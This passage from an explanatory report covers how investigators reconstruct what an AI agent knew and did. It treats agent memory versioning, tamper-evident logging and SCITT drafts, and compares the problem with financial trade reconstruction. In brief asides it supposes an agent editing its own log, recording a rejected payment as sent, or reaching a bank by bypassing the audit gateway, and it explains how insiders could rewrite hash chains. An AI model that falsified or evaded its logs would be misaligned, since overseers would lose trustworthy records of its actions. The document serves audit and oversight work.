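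The best-known exception is Graphiti, the engine inside a commercial memory service called Zep. The paper *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how Graphiti stores each incoming message in full and uses a language model to extract facts from it. Each fact carries four timestamps, which record when it started and stopped being true in the world and when Graphiti created and expired it. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related old ones. If the new fact contradicts an old one over the same period, Graphiti keeps the old fact and sets its end date to the new fact's start date.

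Graphiti's dates of validity are a model's estimates. Its instructions tell the model to turn phrases such as "two weeks ago" into dates, and to use the date of the message for any fact in the present tense. If the supplier wrote "our account is 222" on 4 March, Graphiti would presumably date the change to 4 March instead of 1 March. Each fact links back to its source message, so an investigator can check the date against the original wording.

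The other is that Graphiti, as the paper describes it, puts the new end date on the old fact itself. In the supplier's case, the stored fact would now show account 111 as valid from 10 January until 1 March, and as expired on 4 March at 10:00. The two-interval query for 3 March at 15:00 would then return nothing, although Graphiti listed 111 as current at that time. To get the right answer, the investigator has to use the expiry time to identify and ignore any end date added after the time being queried. The table above avoids the problem by leaving row 1 unchanged and adding row 2.

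Several newer systems keep both times. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes one called Engram, which timestamps raw messages and extracted facts and links each fact to the one it replaced. Engram extracts facts in the background, so a message may be on file for a while before the facts in it are. An investigator who searched only the extracted facts would then date the agent's access to the information too late.

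Niksarli and Baheti's store comes closer to the textbook design. It gives each memory a permanent identity and adds a new version at every update, and its historical search applies the same two-interval test as above. But the agent's search tool accepts only a valid time. With no transaction time set, the filter lets through versions that have since been replaced, so a search about the supplier on 3 March could return both 111 and 222. An investigator should query the store directly and set both times.

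A language model that decides which of two conflicting facts to keep may decide differently if asked again. *TOKI* (Ziming Wang, 2026) shows that if the model prefers one fact with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9. The rates measured in Wang's experiments followed this formula. An investigator therefore can't recover what a memory contained by rerunning its update step, so the system has to log each decision when the model makes it.

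Wang compared eight memory systems. Every existing system that let a model settle conflicts had at least one of three faults: the same decision could come out differently when repeated, simultaneous updates could leave the store inconsistent, or the losing fact could become unrecoverable. Wang's design still lets a model settle conflicts but writes the losing fact to a separate audit row. In a controlled test, the losing fact could always be recovered with that row and never without it.

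Yadav's MemStrata uses a rule instead of the model, wherever it can, to decide whether a new fact replaces a stored one. If the two have the same subject and relation but different values, the new fact replaces the old one, which stays on file marked as retired. Yadav tested this on four sets of changing facts, such as software settings and version numbers. When forced to answer, a standard retrieval system gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% for MemStrata. The tests used a small model and 20 to 30 neatly worded scenarios per set, so performance on ordinary e-mail could be much worse.

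Always replacing an older value with the newest one is also risky for an agent that pays invoices, because a fraudster's invoice with a new account number could cause the database to mark the supplier's real account number as outdated. The database would still hold the real number, so an investigator could at least see what had happened.

### What the tests leave out

Most tests of these systems measure how well an agent answers questions about long conversations. On one such benchmark, LongMemEval, Rasmussen and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 60.2% of questions correctly with the whole conversation in context and 71.2% with Zep. On questions that required reasoning about dates, the score rose from 45.1% to 62.4%. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may gain less. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) also criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval.

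Niksarli and Baheti did test historical search, though on only 60 questions, ten of each type. Ordinary search placed the answer in its top ten results for five of the eight questions about dates, and historical search did so for three. They blame the order of operations, because historical search first fetches the 100 versions most similar to the question and only then removes those from the wrong period, so the right version may rank too low or drop out. A difference of two questions is tiny, but the mechanism is plausible. A failed similarity search therefore doesn't show that a fact was missing from the store, so investigators should filter by time first, then read everything that remains.

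None of these tests checks whether a memory can return what it held at a past moment. Yadav says that MemStrata keeps old facts for queries about past states, but that the paper does not evaluate those queries. *Time and Space* (2026), which reviews the field as of November, notes that the evaluation of one leading bitemporal design emphasises conversational benchmarks. A researcher could easily build the missing test by feeding a memory a series of changes, saving a full copy after each one, and later comparing the memory's answers to as-recorded queries with the saved copies.

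### When the recorded times mislead

An as-recorded query depends on accurate timestamps, and even those cover only one database. Large systems often answer reads from a replica, a copy that lags behind the main database, or from a cache of recent results. Suppose that on 4 March the agent read from a replica that was ten minutes behind. A read at 10:04 would have returned 111, though the main database had held 222 for four minutes. An investigator who queried the main database as of 10:04 would wrongly conclude that the agent saw 222, and only a log of the value the agent received would correct the error.

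Agent memories have caches too. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running agents that keeps its memory in files but normally answers the agent's queries from a faster copy. When companies pass data from one system to another, each system has its own transaction time. The procurement department may have recorded account 222 on 2 March and the payments department on 4 March, so the investigator has to query the database the agent used.

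Mismatched clocks can reverse the conclusion. The read at 09:58 was timed by the clock on the agent's machine, and the correction at 10:00 by the clock on the database server. If the agent's clock was three minutes slow, the read happened at 10:01 and returned 222. The best protection is to have the database return its own timestamp or version number with every read, so that a single clock orders both events. Some databases, including SQL Server, also stamp a row with the time the transaction began. If a change began at 10:00 and finished at 10:06, the history shows 222 on file at 10:05, when no ordinary reader could yet have seen it.

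Backdated entries can be legitimate, as the clerk's correction on 4 March was. But because people choose the valid time, they can also backdate an entry to shift blame. After a bad payment, an employee could enter a fraud warning on 5 March with a valid date of 1 March. A report that showed only valid time would then suggest that the agent had ignored the warning. The transaction time would show that the warning was entered on 5 March, provided that nobody had been able to alter that time.

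Valid time can also be wrong because a fact stays valid in the database until someone records that it has ended, and often nobody states this directly. *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* cites the STALE benchmark, in which, for example, a user mentions a leg injury, which implies that they have stopped cycling to work. The best model got about 55% of cases right. An open end date therefore means only that nobody had recorded a change.

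Bulk imports give many facts the same misleading transaction time. Snodgrass and Ahn mention that companies often enter salary changes in batches once or twice a month, so the recorded date doesn't show when anyone learned of the raise. The problem is worse when a company moves to new software. If it loads its whole supplier list into a new database on 1 February, every row appears to date from that day, and an as-recorded query for January returns nothing. The company can preserve the old system's recorded dates by copying them into ordinary columns. Snodgrass and Ahn call such dates user-defined time because the database stores them without interpreting them, so an investigator has to query those columns explicitly for anything before the move.

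Many outside sources, like the web pages discussed earlier, keep no history that the operator can query. If the agent checks an account number against a bank's online service, the operator has to save the answer when it arrives, much as trading firms must with market quotes.

### Other ways to keep the history

Event sourcing stores every change as an event and works out the current state by replaying the events in order. To recover the state at 15:00 on 3 March, an investigator replays everything up to that moment. Springdrift works this way. It derives its current state from append-only files and logs every model call, tool execution and delegated task as part of a tree. An event log preserves more of how a record came to change than a bitemporal table does. But the events need valid dates to handle facts recorded after they took effect, and replaying them requires the software that interpreted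 them at the time, because a changed version can produce a different state from the same events.

In Springdrift, an agent can also read a value that depends on the read time and was never on file. The system lowers its confidence in a fact as the fact ages, using the formula *c* = *c*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the fact's age and *h* is normally 30 days. A fact stored with a confidence of 0.8 reaches the agent with 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60. No file contains the lower figures, so the investigator has to calculate them from the read time and the value of *h* in force at that time.

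Investigators sometimes have to reconstruct an event history from logs that weren't designed for that purpose. The personal assistant OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files with no version history. Gruber and Hilgert found that they could recover older versions of those files from OpenClaw's transcripts, which include the contents of the agent's file reads, writes and edits. This method misses any change the user makes in a text editor. OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs, but it deletes those older than 24 hours.

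Table snapshots are the simplest method. The operator copies the whole table every night and keeps the copies. Snodgrass and Ahn rejected full copies as a way to build such a database because they repeat every row that has not changed. Storage is much cheaper now, and the more serious drawback is that a snapshot doesn't record what happened between copies. The copies from the nights of 3 and 4 March would show that the account changed sometime on the 4th, but not whether it changed before the agent's second payment.

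The operator can also save a copy of every result the agent reads. These copies are the most direct evidence of what entered the context, and they work for any source, including web pages and lagging replicas. However, they don't reflect later corrections to the source. In an example from XTDB, a model scored a customer using a count of three support tickets. Five days later, the support team corrected the count to eight. A saved result would show the three, but not the correction or when the company learned of it. Saved results also don't show what the agent could have read but didn't. They may not last long either. According to XTDB, Temporal, a popular system for running multi-step workflows, usually keeps them for 30 to 90 days unless the operator exports the history.

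| Method | Payment on 3 March | Payment on 4 March | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitemporal table | 111 on file, 222 correct | 222 on file | What the agent read |
| Event sourcing | The same, if events carry valid dates | 222 on file | Depends on old software |
| Nightly snapshots | 111 on file the nights before and after | Unsettled | Changes during the day |
| Copy of every result | Agent read 111 | Agent read 111 at 09:58 | Unread facts and later corrections |

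An operator who can manage only one of these should probably save the results, since only they resolve the question of the second payment and they depend least on clocks and replicas. For tables that determine where money goes, though, versioning takes little enough storage to add as well. If a company has 5,000 suppliers and each changes its bank details once in five years, the history grows by about 2,000 rows a year.

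## How can an investigator tell whether a log has been altered?

Saved results, read logs and version histories are useful evidence only if nobody has changed them. After the invoice agent pays a fraudster, an employee may want to remove the entry showing that the agent had opened the supplier's warning, because it makes the company look careless. A fraudster who broke into the company's systems may want to hide how they got in. The agent may also have been able to edit its own log.

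A tamper-evident log lets a later reader detect such changes, though it does not necessarily prevent them. The methods for building one are decades old and take little computation. Most rely on digests, which are short fingerprints of texts.

### Linking the entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a digest of fixed length. Many logs use SHA-256, whose digests are 32 bytes long. If one letter of the text changes, the digest changes completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

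A hash chain calculates each digest from the current entry and the digest before it:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1), *r*(*i*))

Here *r*(*i*) is the entry, H is the hash function, and *h*(0) is an agreed starting value. Every digest therefore depends on all the entries up to that point.

A toy hash function can show the effect. It multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds the number in the entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder, starting from a digest of 0. In this example, an employee changes the second of three entries so that the agent seems to have opened a newsletter (message 205) instead of the supplier's warning (message 204).

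| Entry | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened message 310 (the invoice) | 310 | 310 |
| 2. Opened message 204, changed to 205 | 841 | 842 |
| 3. Paid $950 | 102 | 133 |

The log stores the digests 310, 841 and 102. If the employee changes only the text of the second entry, an investigator who recalculates its digest gets 842 instead of 841. If the employee also replaces 841 with 842, the third digest no longer matches. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every digest from the second entry to the end.

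A mismatch does not show who changed the log or why. Software can write the same data in more than one way, such as 950 or 950.0, and each version has its own digest, so well-designed logs use a fixed field order and number format. An investigator who finds a mismatch should check whether someone upgraded the logging software at that point before suspecting a cover-up.

### Lodging a digest outside

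Recalculating the rest of the chain is easy, because the hash function is public and needs no secret key. An ordinary computer can redo a million entries in seconds. So anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a chain that passes every check. They can also delete entries from the end. In the example, deleting the payment leaves two entries whose digests are still correct.

An investigator can detect both tricks if the operator has given an outside party an anchor, which is a copy of the latest digest, ideally with the number of entries. If the company's auditor holds a note reading "3 entries, 102", neither the rewritten chain, which ends in 133, nor the shortened one will match it.

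Anchors protect only the entries that came before them. Suppose the company lodges an anchor every hour and the agent makes a payment at 14:05. Until 15:00, someone with enough access could rewrite everything since 14:00, including the payment. If they did so after 15:00, the log would no longer match the 15:00 anchor. Regular anchors also help locate a change. If a log matches the 14:00 anchor but not the 15:00 one, the altered entries must be from that hour.

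Linking digests goes back to 1991, when Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a service for dating documents. Each certificate would depend on earlier ones, so even a dishonest service would struggle to backdate a document. Modern time-stamping authorities do a simpler job. They receive a log's digest, without seeing the log itself, and return a signed statement that they had the digest at a certain time.

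Such a timestamp proves that a log existed by that time, but not that it was the only one. A dishonest operator could keep two versions, have both timestamped, and later produce the more flattering one. To rule this out, the operator has to commit in advance to a single public place for its anchors, where everyone sees the same list.

The same methods can protect a bitemporal database. If the company chains and anchors every new row, an administrator can't secretly change the record of when somebody entered a fraud warning.

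Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten or deleted until a set date, and brokers have long used it to meet their record-keeping rules. It complements a chain well, but the investigator should find out who controlled its settings, because some products let a senior administrator lift the lock. It also protects only the files that are saved to it.

### Signatures and disposable keys

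An operator can also sign each entry with a secret key. This stops outsiders from forging entries, but whoever holds the key can change an entry and sign it again. An intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log usually gets the key too.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect entries written before a break-in that takes little computation. In designs of this kind, the software uses a secret key to calculate a check code for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds only the current key. Recovering the key for entry 499 would require reversing the hash function, so the intruder can't produce valid codes for older entries. An auditor who kept a copy of the first key can recalculate all the later keys and check every code.

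This method works well against an intruder, but a dishonest operator could get around it by keeping the first key. It also doesn't protect entries written after the break-in.

### Proving one entry among a million

To check a chain against an anchor, the investigator needs every entry between the one in question and the anchor. Checking them all is slow for a large log, and it can expose a lot of private material unrelated to the incident.

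A Merkle tree avoids both problems. It combines the digests of neighbouring entries in pairs, combines the resulting digests in pairs, and continues until one digest remains. The operator anchors only that digest. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight, the operator supplies the entry and three digests, which cover entry 4, entries 1 and 2 together, and entries 5 to 8 together. The investigator combines them in order and checks that the result equals the anchored digest.

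The number of digests in such an inclusion proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds one more digest. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two methods on a log of 80 million events. Proving that the log contained a given event could take 800 megabytes of data with a classic hash chain, and took 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree.

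They also showed how to construct a consistency proof, which proves that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor holds Monday's top digest, which covers three entries, and Tuesday's, which covers seven. The operator sends five digests, for entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor rebuilds Monday's top digest from the first two and Tuesday's from all five. If both match the ones the auditor holds, Tuesday's log begins with the same three entries as Monday's. Certificate Transparency, a 2013 design for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, relies on both kinds of proof.

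Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator may be dishonest from the start, which seems right when the operator could be liable for what its agent did. But their method depends on outsiders checking the log. They point out that tampering goes unnoticed if nobody asks for a proof, and that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular entry can change it without being caught. Auditors also have to compare the digests they receive with one another, in case the operator has shown them different logs. If no one has checked an anchor since the company set it up, investigators may discover after an incident that it stopped months earlier.

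### Two designs for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents that combines a chain, Merkle trees and anchors. For each action, the recorder stores the tool call that the model proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval and the text the approver saw, the call that ran, and its effects. It also stores the software versions, digests of the documents the agent had retrieved, and the identity of any agent that delegated the task.

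The recorder leaves out the chain of thought, partly because its form varies between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. The log therefore can't show whether the invoice agent believed the supplier's warning. The document digests could confirm that the agent retrieved the warning before it paid, but not that the text was still in its context when it paid.

The recorder groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree, links each tree's top digest to the previous tree's, and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The operator keeps the events themselves.

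In tests on invented workloads, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The overhead is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper presents the full figures as overhead. The added time is trivial next to a model call, which usually takes seconds. Preparing an anchor took roughly 30 milliseconds, once every 100 events, and the software could do it in the background.

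The price of anchoring depends mostly on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring once every 100 events costs $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, that interval leaves up to 100 seconds of the most recent events exposed to tampering. Anchoring every ten events would reduce that to ten seconds and cost about $23 per 100,000 events on the cheaper network.

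The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected every reordering but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry, because each entry in this design stores the digest of the one before it, and nothing follows the last. Adding the Merkle trees made both changes detectable. When they created a second, internally valid version of the log, only the anchors exposed it.

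These detection rates are less reassuring than they look. The simulated attackers evidently did not recalculate the digests after editing the log. If they had, the chain alone would have caught none of the edits. An insider who understood the system would recalculate them, so in practice detection depends heavily on the anchors.

Most companies probably don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a time-stamping authority or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They think a blockchain is worthwhile for disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. They did not test the alternatives. The blockchain holds only digests, so if the operator loses the events, the digests prove that a log existed but not what it contained.

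The audit log in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) is simpler. aiAuthZ is a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and decides whether to allow each tool call. It adds a row to a single chain for every decision and every attempt to verify a user's identity. Each row contains a sequence number, its own digest and the previous row's digest, so a checking tool can report whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong link to the previous row or changed content.

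The gateway supplies the latest digest, but the operator has to store it externally as an anchor. Kodathala warns that without this step, someone with full access to the database could rewrite the entire table undetected. If a company calls its log "tamper-evident", an investigator should therefore ask to see the anchors.

The gateway also holds the secret keys that users need to authenticate their messages, so it could in principle forge a message from a manager. Kodathala acknowledges that the company can use the gateway's records to confirm that a manager sent an instruction, but that the records would not prove this to an outsider who distrusts the company. Separate signing keys that only the users hold would fix this, but they would add more keys to manage and slow down messages.

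### Draft standards

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general standard called *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). Under this design, known as SCITT, a producer registers a signed statement with a log service and gets back a receipt that ties the statement to the log. The IETF does not yet have a standard specifically for AI agents' audit records, but at least four drafts adapt SCITT to agents.

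The drafts are proposals that anyone may submit, and they expire after six months unless renewed. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), for example, had an expiry date of 15 October 2026. The drafts also change quickly. In June, Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, promised records of what an agent "did". By August, Toraman had changed this to what the agent "was recorded as doing", which is more accurate because a log can show only what was recorded.

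The drafts disagree about how much to keep. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit log and stores their digests instead. *Verifiable ACRs* (IETF, 2026) defines a format for whole conversations, including tool calls and reasoning. An investigator trying to establish what an agent knew would much prefer the whole conversation. For an operator who needs a log now, keeping the text and lodging the anchors probably matter more than which format becomes the standard.

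### Intact, complete and true

A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since the software wrote them. It is complete if it includes every event it should have recorded, and true if its entries were accurate when written. Chains and anchors establish only integrity. In the table below, the log passes its checks in every case but the first.

| What happened | Which property fails | What could reveal it |
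|---|---|---|
| An employee edited an entry after it was anchored | Integrity | The anchor |
| The agent opened the warning through a tool that bypassed the log | Completeness | The mail server's log |
| The agent logged "payment sent", but the bank had rejected it | Truth | The bank's reply |
| The manager's screen showed account 222, but the software paid 333 | Truth, if the log contains only what the screen showed | The request the bank received |

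An anchor preserves false entries as well as true ones, and investigators have already found falsified entries in a real incident. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) allows a record to describe an action as "confirmed" only if it includes a digest of the response. Otherwise, the action counts only as sent. The record must also show whether the gateway observed the effect itself or is passing on a report from other software. Someone could still make up a response and calculate its digest, but these rules prevent software that follows them from recording an attempt as a success.

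Imported records remain a problem because an anchor proves only when they entered the log. Mih would require the company to mark such records as "backfilled" and would treat their original dates as unproven unless independent evidence supports them.

An investigator can check that the software carried out the action a person approved only if the log records both. The Flight Recorder has separate fields for the approval text and the executed call, so the investigator can compare them. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) goes further and ties each approval to the exact bytes of the request, so an approval does not match a later request with a different account number. But the person may still have seen something else on the screen, so the log should also include the text or image they saw.

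Hashing cannot reveal an event that was never logged. In 2025, Microsoft's audit log omitted files that Copilot had read, and a hash chain would have verified that log as unaltered despite the missing entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not aim for completeness. Mih similarly notes that if a gateway blocks a payment and records nothing, the log looks the same as if nobody had asked for the payment.

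The most useful remedy is to have the component that performs the action write the entry, and to keep the log where the agent can't access it. For the invoice agent, that component would be the payment tool or a gateway in front of it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each outside service record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own record, though the company that controls the platform still could.

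An agent may also be able to take the same action without going through the gateway. Kodathala notes that this can happen when software keeps its own built-in tools switched on. The investigator should therefore list every way the agent could have reached the bank, including a command line, a saved password or a second agent, and check whether each left a log.

Logging an action both before and after it happens also helps reveal missing records. Sharif's draft would require this for any payment by a system that EU law classes as high-risk, with the second entry recording the outcome. If the second entry is missing, the software may have crashed, or someone may have removed the entry. Because the first entry is written before the action, it exists even if the action disables the log. Each session should end with an entry that gives the number of records, which makes a missing end easier to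 notice.

Sequence numbers reveal a missing event only if that event received a number. If the logging software assigns the numbers, an event that never reached it leaves no gap. The payment tool should instead number its own requests, and the log should copy those numbers. A jump from 41 to 43 then shows that the log is missing a payment request, even if the log's own chain is intact.

The best check on completeness is usually a log kept by another party. If the company's log shows 41 payments on 3 March and the bank's shows 42, the investigator can match them by reference number to find the missing one. The mail server's log can likewise show that the agent's account fetched a message missing from the agent's log. Mih's draft would let each record show how much evidence the other party had contributed, from nothing, through an acknowledgement of receipt, to a signed result. No other party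 logs the agent's purely internal steps, so omissions there are much harder to find.

Special hardware could narrow the gap further. Some processors can issue a signed statement of which program they are running, which is called remote attestation. A gateway on such a processor could prove to an outsider that it was running the published version, with its logging code intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work. Attestation would not catch actions that bypass the gateway. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if every party that keeps records colludes.

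### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Suppose the supplier's bookkeeper asks the company to erase her e-mails, which are also in the agent's log. If the company simply deletes those entries, the chain breaks, and an outsider can't tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up.

The usual solution is to keep the content out of the chain. The software encrypts the text of each entry, stores it separately, and puts only its digest in the chain. To erase the text, the company destroys the key. The encrypted copies become unreadable, even in forgotten backups, and the chain still passes its checks.

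Destroying a key erases an entry only if nobody can recreate the key. The Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch of 100 events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. This lets the company give investigators the keys to, say, three events and keep the other 97 in the batch private, but it makes erasure harder. Anyone with the batch key can recalculate the key for every event in the batch, and anyone with the master secret can recalculate the batch key. To erase one event, the company would have to destroy both the batch key and the master secret, and re-encrypt whatever it wanted to keep. Using a separate random key for each person or entry avoids this problem but gives the company many more keys to manage.

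aiAuthZ calls its method "crypto-erasure", but it deletes the encrypted text and not a key. The chain survives, because its digests do not depend on the encrypted copy, and the gateway logs the erasure as a new entry. Copies in old backups would remain readable to anyone with the key, so the company has to clear those as well.

In Sharif's draft, the company replaces an erased entry with a marker that contains the reason for the erasure and the entry's original digest. An investigator can check that digest against the following entry, so the company can't substitute a different one without breaking the chain. But the company could use a false erasure request to remove an embarrassing entry. An investigator who finds a marker near the time of an incident should ask for the erasure request.

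A digest can reveal personal data if the text is easy to guess. An eight-digit account number, for example, has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can calculate all their digests in minutes or less. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before calculating the digest, and destroying that value along with the key.

With a plain digest, an investigator could confirm that the supplier's copy of the warning was word for word what the agent had read, even though the company had erased its own copy. If the digest includes a random value, this check is impossible once that value is gone. A reasonable compromise might be to use plain digests for long texts such as e-mails, which are hard to guess, and random values for short fields such as account numbers. It is less clear whether the law would accept this. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether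 destroying keys satisfies European law, since that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what the remaining metadata reveals.

Routine deletion of old entries raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule, such as removing low-importance entries after a year, and then prove that it deleted nothing else. Destroying keys on a schedule doesn't by itself provide that proof, and it can't be undone. A company that suspects an incident therefore has to stop destroying keys as promptly as it stops deleting files.

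## How do financial regulators reconstruct a trade?

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. When a broker gives a customer a bad price, or a market suddenly collapses, regulators need to know which orders, prices and messages each trader had at the time. They call rebuilding this history "trade reconstruction". It depends on records that competing firms keep, and some of the most detailed rules about those records exist because an earlier reconstruction was slow.

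### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The federal agencies that regulate trading in shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had to explain why. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out twelve days later. The final staff report, dated 30 September, took nearly five months. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) announced it the next day in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*.

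The final report traced the start of the collapse to one large sale of futures on the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) says an institutional firm used a trading program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth over $4 billion, when buyers were already scarce. The program's selling rate depended on trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price, so it sold faster as volume rose.

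The CFTC found this seller quickly because the contracts traded on a single exchange, whose log recorded the account behind each order. Within a week of the crash, the CFTC's chairman could tell Congress when the seller had started and stopped. Tracing share trades took much longer because shares traded on many exchanges and private venues. None of the SEC's usual sources had the whole history of an order. In testimony that May, the SEC's chairman described collecting extensive data from exchanges, brokers, trading firms and asset managers.

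| Source in May 2010 | What it contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue sheets", brokers' answers to regulators' requests | Completed trades and the customers' names | Orders, quotes, cancellations and the time of each trade |
| Order Audit Trail System | Orders in Nasdaq-listed and some unlisted shares | Orders in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange |
| Each exchange's own log | Orders that reached that exchange | What happened to an order before it arrived |
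| Public data feeds | Trades and the best quotes | Orders at worse prices, and who had placed them |

Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the SEC analysed trades in over 19 billion shares, and the best quotes on each exchange for over 7,800 securities in each millisecond of the day. But the best quotes did not show how many buyers remained at lower prices, which mattered once sellers had filled the first few buyers' orders. To find out, staff had to combine the exchanges' order books, which list the orders still waiting to trade.

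The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains why joining such sources was slow and prone to error. Analysts first had to convert the data into one format. Then they had to match records using fields that two sources shared, such as an order number. Often there were no shared fields, or they were too coarse to tell orders apart. For example, if a broker sent out two orders for 100 shares at the same price in the same second, nobody could tell from price, size and time which one an exchange had filled.

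The staff interviewed firms to find out why so many had stopped trading that afternoon, which even perfect data would not have shown. The staff learned that many firms had systems that paused their trading automatically when prices moved too fast, and that people then had to decide whether it was safe to resume.

It is hard to say how much a better audit trail would have helped. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* quotes Adam Sussman, an analyst at the consultancy TABB Group, who thought it might have cut the work from five months to a few weeks but would not have reduced the damage that day. He doubted that the time saved was worth $4 billion, the estimated cost of building the audit trail at the time.

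### Following one order

The SEC went ahead anyway and adopted Rule 613 in July 2012, as it recounts in a later order. The rule required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail. The system covers listed shares and options and some unlisted shares, but not futures, so regulators studying another crash like the one in 2010 would still have to join two sets of records.

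Brokers and exchanges must report when they receive or create an order, send it on, change it, cancel it or fill it. The sender and the receiver both report each handover. Suppose a customer asks her broker to buy 500 shares at no more than $20.05 each. The broker sends the order to an exchange, which fills 300 shares, and she then cancels the rest. In simplified form, with invented identifiers and times, the reports would look like this:

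| Recorded time | Reported by | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:00.120 | Broker | Received the customer's order | Account F-77, order A-501 |
| 10:15:00.148 | Broker | Sent the order to the exchange | Order A-501, route R-88 |
| 10:15:00.131 | Exchange | Received the order | Route R-88, order X-904 |
| 10:15:00.132 | Exchange | Filled 300 shares at $20.04 | Order X-904, trade T-12 |
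| 10:15:42.610 | Exchange | Cancelled the other 200 | Order X-904 |

The central system links these reports one pair at a time to form what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". A-501 connects the broker's two reports, R-88 connects the broker to the exchange, and X-904 connects the exchange's three. The system then gives all five reports the same order number, say C-3001. The seller's chain also contains T-12, so an investigator can follow the other side of the trade.

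No firm has to know the whole chain for this to work, but each handover needs an identifier that both sides record. If the broker reports R-89 by mistake, the system finds one order with no recorded recipient and another with no recorded sender. The error is visible because both sides report the handover. Some trading firms want to end this double reporting for orders sent to exchanges because it duplicates so much data.

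The exchange in the table seems to have received the order 17 milliseconds before the broker sent it, because the broker's clock was fast. The rules allow this discrepancy. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official American time, but brokers have a margin of 50 milliseconds, or one second for orders that people handle manually. The shared identifier R-88 establishes the true sequence.

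Without a shared identifier, the investigator must rely on the brokers' clocks to put events in order. Suppose a second broker bought the same shares for itself and recorded the time as 10:15:00.090. That is 30 milliseconds before the recorded time of the customer's order, but two brokers' clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so the purchase may have come afterwards. Firms must record electronic events to the millisecond or finer, but finer timestamps don't make the clocks more accurate.

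### Finding the customer

Only the broker can interpret the account code F-77, so the system also creates a customer code that lets regulators follow a customer across several brokers. The broker transforms the customer's social security number into an interim value, and an isolated database transforms that value into the customer code. Because the same number always produces the same code, a regulator can find all of a customer's accounts without the audit trail storing the number. This method works less well for foreign customers, who may give different identity documents to different brokers and so end up with several codes.

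The regulator has to send the account codes to the brokers to learn who the customer is. Regulators can still request blue sheets, which brokers normally have ten business days to provide, but blue sheets do not include the audit trail's account or customer codes. The SEC and the industry are therefore discussing a new request system that would match names to account codes.

### When the data arrive

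Regulators get audit trail data after a delay. If the customer in the example trades on a Monday, her broker and the exchange must report by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and the operator sends back errors by noon. Regulators can get the raw data by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Firms must send corrections by 8 a.m. on Thursday, and the corrected, linked data are due by 8 a.m. on the following Tuesday. On this timetable, linked data about the crash of Thursday, 6 May 2010 would have been ready on 14 May.

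An investigator also has to know when each firm's reporting day ends. A broker's ends at 4:15 p.m. and an exchange's at midnight, so a trade at 5 p.m. on Monday appears under Tuesday in the broker's reports and under Monday in the exchange's.

The deadlines apply only to what firms must report, and the SEC has waived several requirements because of their cost:

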